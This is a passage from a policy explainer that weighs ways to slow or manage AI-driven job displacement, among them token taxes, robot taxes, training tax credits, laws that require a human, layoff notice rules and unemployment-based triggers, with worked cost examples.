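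A 10% tax on the whole $40,000 would delay the change by about five months. But the government would have to tax spending on the staff who install and check the AI as well as on tokens, and some of those jobs are the new work it wants to encourage.

A fixed tax per token would become a larger share of the price as tokens became cheaper. A tax of $1 per million tokens is 10% of the price when a million tokens cost $10, and 100% when they cost $1. However, companies divide text into tokens in different ways, so a fixed tax would encourage them to put more text into each token.

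According to the Reason Foundation, some supporters of taxes on AI computing want to slow AI down, while others want to replace the income tax revenue that governments will lose if people earn less. A small token tax is much better suited to raising money than to slowing AI, because it changes few decisions.

### Taxing the replacement of workers

An automation tax could apply only when a company replaces a worker. In October 2025, Senate Democrats proposed a "robot tax" in Senator Bernie Sanders' *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers*. According to Brookings, New York lawmakers have introduced bills that would tax companies for replacing workers or deny those companies subsidies. Bill Gates suggested a robot tax nearly ten years ago, partly to slow automation, and has recently called for taxes on robots and AI tokens.

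The Senate report describes AI as computer systems that perform complex tasks normally requiring human reasoning, and automation as technology that can do repetitive or mechanical tasks. Because these definitions cover only what a machine can do, a tax on replacing workers would need a separate test of whether a machine had replaced a worker. So would the tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*.

The simplest test for an automation tax is whether a company that uses AI has cut its staff. Suppose two companies each have 100 employees and start using AI. One loses a large customer and cuts ten jobs, which it would have done without AI. The other grows by 20% but hires nobody, because AI does the extra work. The tax would charge the first company for ten jobs that AI did not take and miss the 20 jobs that the second would otherwise have created. This is a serious weakness, because the effects of AI so far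 seem to come mainly from reduced hiring.

Companies could also arrange their business to pass the test. A company that wanted to replace its bookkeepers could close the department and hire an accounting firm that uses AI. The accounting firm would not have dismissed anyone. A start-up that had always used AI would also have no earlier employees to count.

Casar's bill needs a test of this kind for open-weight models, which companies can download and run on their own computers. A company running one buys no tokens from an AI developer, so there is no sale to tax. The bill would instead tax the company, but only if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. If a law firm used such a model to draft contracts and then didn't replace a paralegal who left, officials would have to decide whether the model was the reason.

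### Equal taxes on people and machines

Instead of penalising automation, governments could remove the tax advantages that machines have over people. Acemoglu and the economists David Autor and Simon Johnson favour this approach, as does Rajan.

Suppose a clerk earns $50,000 and payroll taxes add 8%, so the employer pays $54,000. AI could do the same work for $52,000. The employer saves $2,000 by replacing the clerk, even though the AI costs $2,000 more than the clerk's wage. If the government abolished the payroll tax or taxed AI at the same 8%, the employer would keep the clerk.

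Taxing workers and machines equally prevents automation that is profitable only because of taxes, which is often so-so automation. But if the AI cost $10,000, equal taxes would make no difference. As AI gets cheaper, equal taxes will change fewer decisions to automate.

The US tax system also treats investment in machines more generously than investment in people's skills, according to Revana Sharfuddin of the Mercatus Center, whose proposals appear in Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025). A company can deduct the full cost of an AI system immediately but faces many restrictions on deducting training. It can give an employee only $5,250 of tax-free help with education. Sharfuddin would remove that cap and let companies deduct all job-related training immediately. This would make it cheaper to move workers to new tasks, though companies could still dismiss them.

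Governments could also pay companies to keep workers. A bill from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler would give companies a tax credit for 30% of the cost of training staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) suggests tax credits over several years for companies that move workers into substantially different roles when they adopt AI.

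These credits avoid some of the difficulty of proving that automation replaced a worker, because officials can check whether a person is still on the payroll. But they pay for jobs that were never at risk. If a company receives $3,000 for each of 1,000 workers and would have kept 900 of them anyway, the government pays $30,000 for each job it saves. Anthropic also warns that the credits could invite fraud and keep unproductive companies in business.

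### Laws that require a person

American states have passed several laws that reserve work for people. In 2025, Illinois banned the use of AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals, and legislators in Florida, New York and Pennsylvania have introduced similar bills, according to Brookings. California law now defines community college faculty as human. Bills in New York, Maine, Texas, Connecticut and other states would protect other jobs, including those of media workers, teachers and commercial truck drivers.

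A ban on replacing workers with AI doesn't weaken as AI gets cheaper. An Illinois college can't use AI in place of a lecturer even if the AI is free. But the benefits of using AI grow as it gets cheaper, so the public gives up more each year to keep the ban.

Other laws are easier to get around. California prohibits companies from advertising products with titles reserved for licensed health professionals, and Oregon does the same for nursing titles. A company can comply by giving its chatbot a different name. These laws may stop customers from mistaking a machine for a nurse, but they don't require anyone to employ nurses.

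Several states have also followed a 2024 California law that requires human judgment in sensitive decisions, such as whether a health insurer will pay for treatment. These laws mainly protect the people affected by the decisions, and they can keep a person involved without saving many jobs. Suppose an insurance employee used to spend 30 minutes on each claim but now spends two minutes reading and approving an AI recommendation. One employee can then do the work of 15 while still making every decision.

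To protect jobs, the law would have to set a minimum time for each decision or a minimum number of staff. Minimum staffing is fairly simple to enforce for trucks, because an inspector can see whether there is a driver in the cab. Self-checkout machines are easy to count too. But the same AI program can answer one customer or a thousand, so a company could get around a rule of one employee for every three AI agents by giving each agent more work. A rule based on output, such as one employee for every 50 claims a day, would be harder to avoid, but officials would need a different number for each kind of work.

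Even where laws that require human judgment work, they protect few jobs. Brookings notes that relatively few people have ever made the decisions these laws cover. Millions of people do clerical work, and hardly any law requires a human to do it.

Some state bills would make employers assess how a new technology would affect jobs before introducing it. This could delay layoffs until the assessment is finished. But unless someone can reject the plan or demand changes, an employer could treat the assessment as a formality.

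### Notice and union contracts

Advance notice slows layoffs without restricting AI. The Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act generally requires large American employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a U.S. House discussion draft from June, includes a section on disclosures under that law. Representative Sara Jacobs and others have introduced a bill that would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the labour department. The bipartisan AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would also require disclosure.

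Reporting a layoff doesn't delay it. Requiring longer notice would, but if the longer period applied only to AI layoffs, employers would have a reason to hide the cause. Suppose a company had to give 180 days' notice for AI layoffs and 60 days for others. If it wanted to dismiss 100 people who earned $1,000 a week each, it could save about $1.7 million in wages by blaming something else. Requiring the same notice whatever the cause would be simpler, and it would also help people who lose their jobs to foreign competitors, since they need time to find new ones too.

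Advance notice of layoffs does not help people a company never hires, but it is well suited to sudden changes such as the closure of a call centre.

Union contracts can set more detailed rules than laws can. Hollywood screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a long strike. Unions know how their members work, so they can judge better than legislators whether a tool helps people or replaces them. They can also accept a new technology in return for a share of the savings, as the West Coast dockworkers did in 1960.

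However, just under 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union, and the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one. Brookings calls this "the great mismatch". A union contract also covers only the employers who sign it. If an insurer's unionised office has to keep its clerks, a non-union competitor can still replace its clerks with AI and offer cheaper insurance.

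### Rules that stop at a border

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, argues that taxing AI would slow its development in the United States and send it elsewhere. Whether developers would leave depends on what the government taxes. If the tax applies to all AI sold to American customers, a developer in California could not avoid it by moving to Canada, because it would still owe tax on its American sales.

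Senator Elizabeth Warren's plan to tax the energy that data centres use is easier to avoid, because a company could serve American customers from a data centre in another country. The tax would also fall on a student using AI for help with chemistry as much as on an employer using it to replace accountants.

Rajan notes that payments to foreign AI companies are harder to track than payments to American ones, though he doesn't think the problem is unsolvable. The problem is harder when a company buys finished work. For example, an American insurer could hire an Irish firm that uses AI to process claims. The insurer would be importing a service rather than tokens, so American officials would need to know how the Irish firm did the work.

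Companies can also avoid a state law by moving work to another state. If New York taxed companies for replacing office staff, a bank could expand its office in New Jersey instead. A law requiring a human driver in every truck on New York's roads would be harder to avoid, because trucks delivering goods in New York have to use those roads.

### Waiting for unemployment to rise

Anthropic's framework links policies to three levels of disruption, with unemployment at about 5%, about 10% and an "unprecedented" rate. At the second, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives for individual firms that "manage the pace of displacement". It insists that these apply to every firm, because a firm that slowed down alone would lose business to the others. Anthropic would leave new kinds of taxes until the third level, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, whereas Casar would start taxing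 AI companies immediately.

A trigger lets a government prepare a rule without restricting AI before there is much harm. But a trigger based on the unemployment rate could be slow. The rate was 4.3% when Anthropic published its framework in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). With about 160 million Americans working, 10% unemployment would mean roughly 9.5 million more people looking for jobs. At the top of McKinsey's range, 1.6 million workers a year would need a new occupation. Even if none of them found one, unemployment would take about six years to reach 10%.

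Unemployment can also stay low while AI does harm, for example if graduates who can't find work go back to university. Conversely, a financial crisis that had little to do with AI could push unemployment to 10%, and the government would then be slowing a technology that might help the recovery.

Anthropic also recommends watching other signs, such as wages, the share of people in the labour force and workers' share of national income. It wants AI developers and other firms to report how they use AI and how this affects their staff, and it proposes a small government unit to look for early warnings. According to Brookings, all current methods of tracking AI's effects rely on indirect signs, such as layoffs in occupations that AI could affect, rather than direct evidence that AI was a main cause.

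The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, a bill from two Democratic and two Republican senators, would improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI was a substantial factor. The bill would not slow AI adoption, but a tax or regulation that responds to displacement can't work well until somebody measures that displacement.

Congress has shown more interest in helping people after they lose their jobs. Many of the latest bills would create training programmes, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced in October would extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the unemployment rate jumped.

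### What the economists' statement asks for

On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, published a short statement called "We Must Act Now". It warns that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in far less time. Possible consequences include widespread job losses and much higher living standards.

The MIT Stone Center's *We Must Act Now* (2026) calls on economists, governments and technology leaders to study the economics of powerful AI and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions needed to steer AI" so that it complements people. The statement does not call for slower adoption or mention taxes, bans or staffing rules. In Brookings' terms, it mostly calls for steers, though "guardrails" could include brakes.

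By the end of that week, it had nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right, according to Axios. The chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed (Lichtenberg, 2026). This range of signatories helps explain why it is so general, since people with such different views could agree that governments should prepare without agreeing on a token tax.

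Some of the organisers do stress speed. Anton Korinek, who was on leave from the University of Virginia to work at Anthropic, said that societies had decades to adapt to earlier technologies but AI "may give us only a few years", according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). That is a reason to consider slowing adoption. But Korinek and Lee Lockwood have argued against taxing AI computing now, and would consider such a tax only if AI systems themselves became major consumers of the economy's resources.
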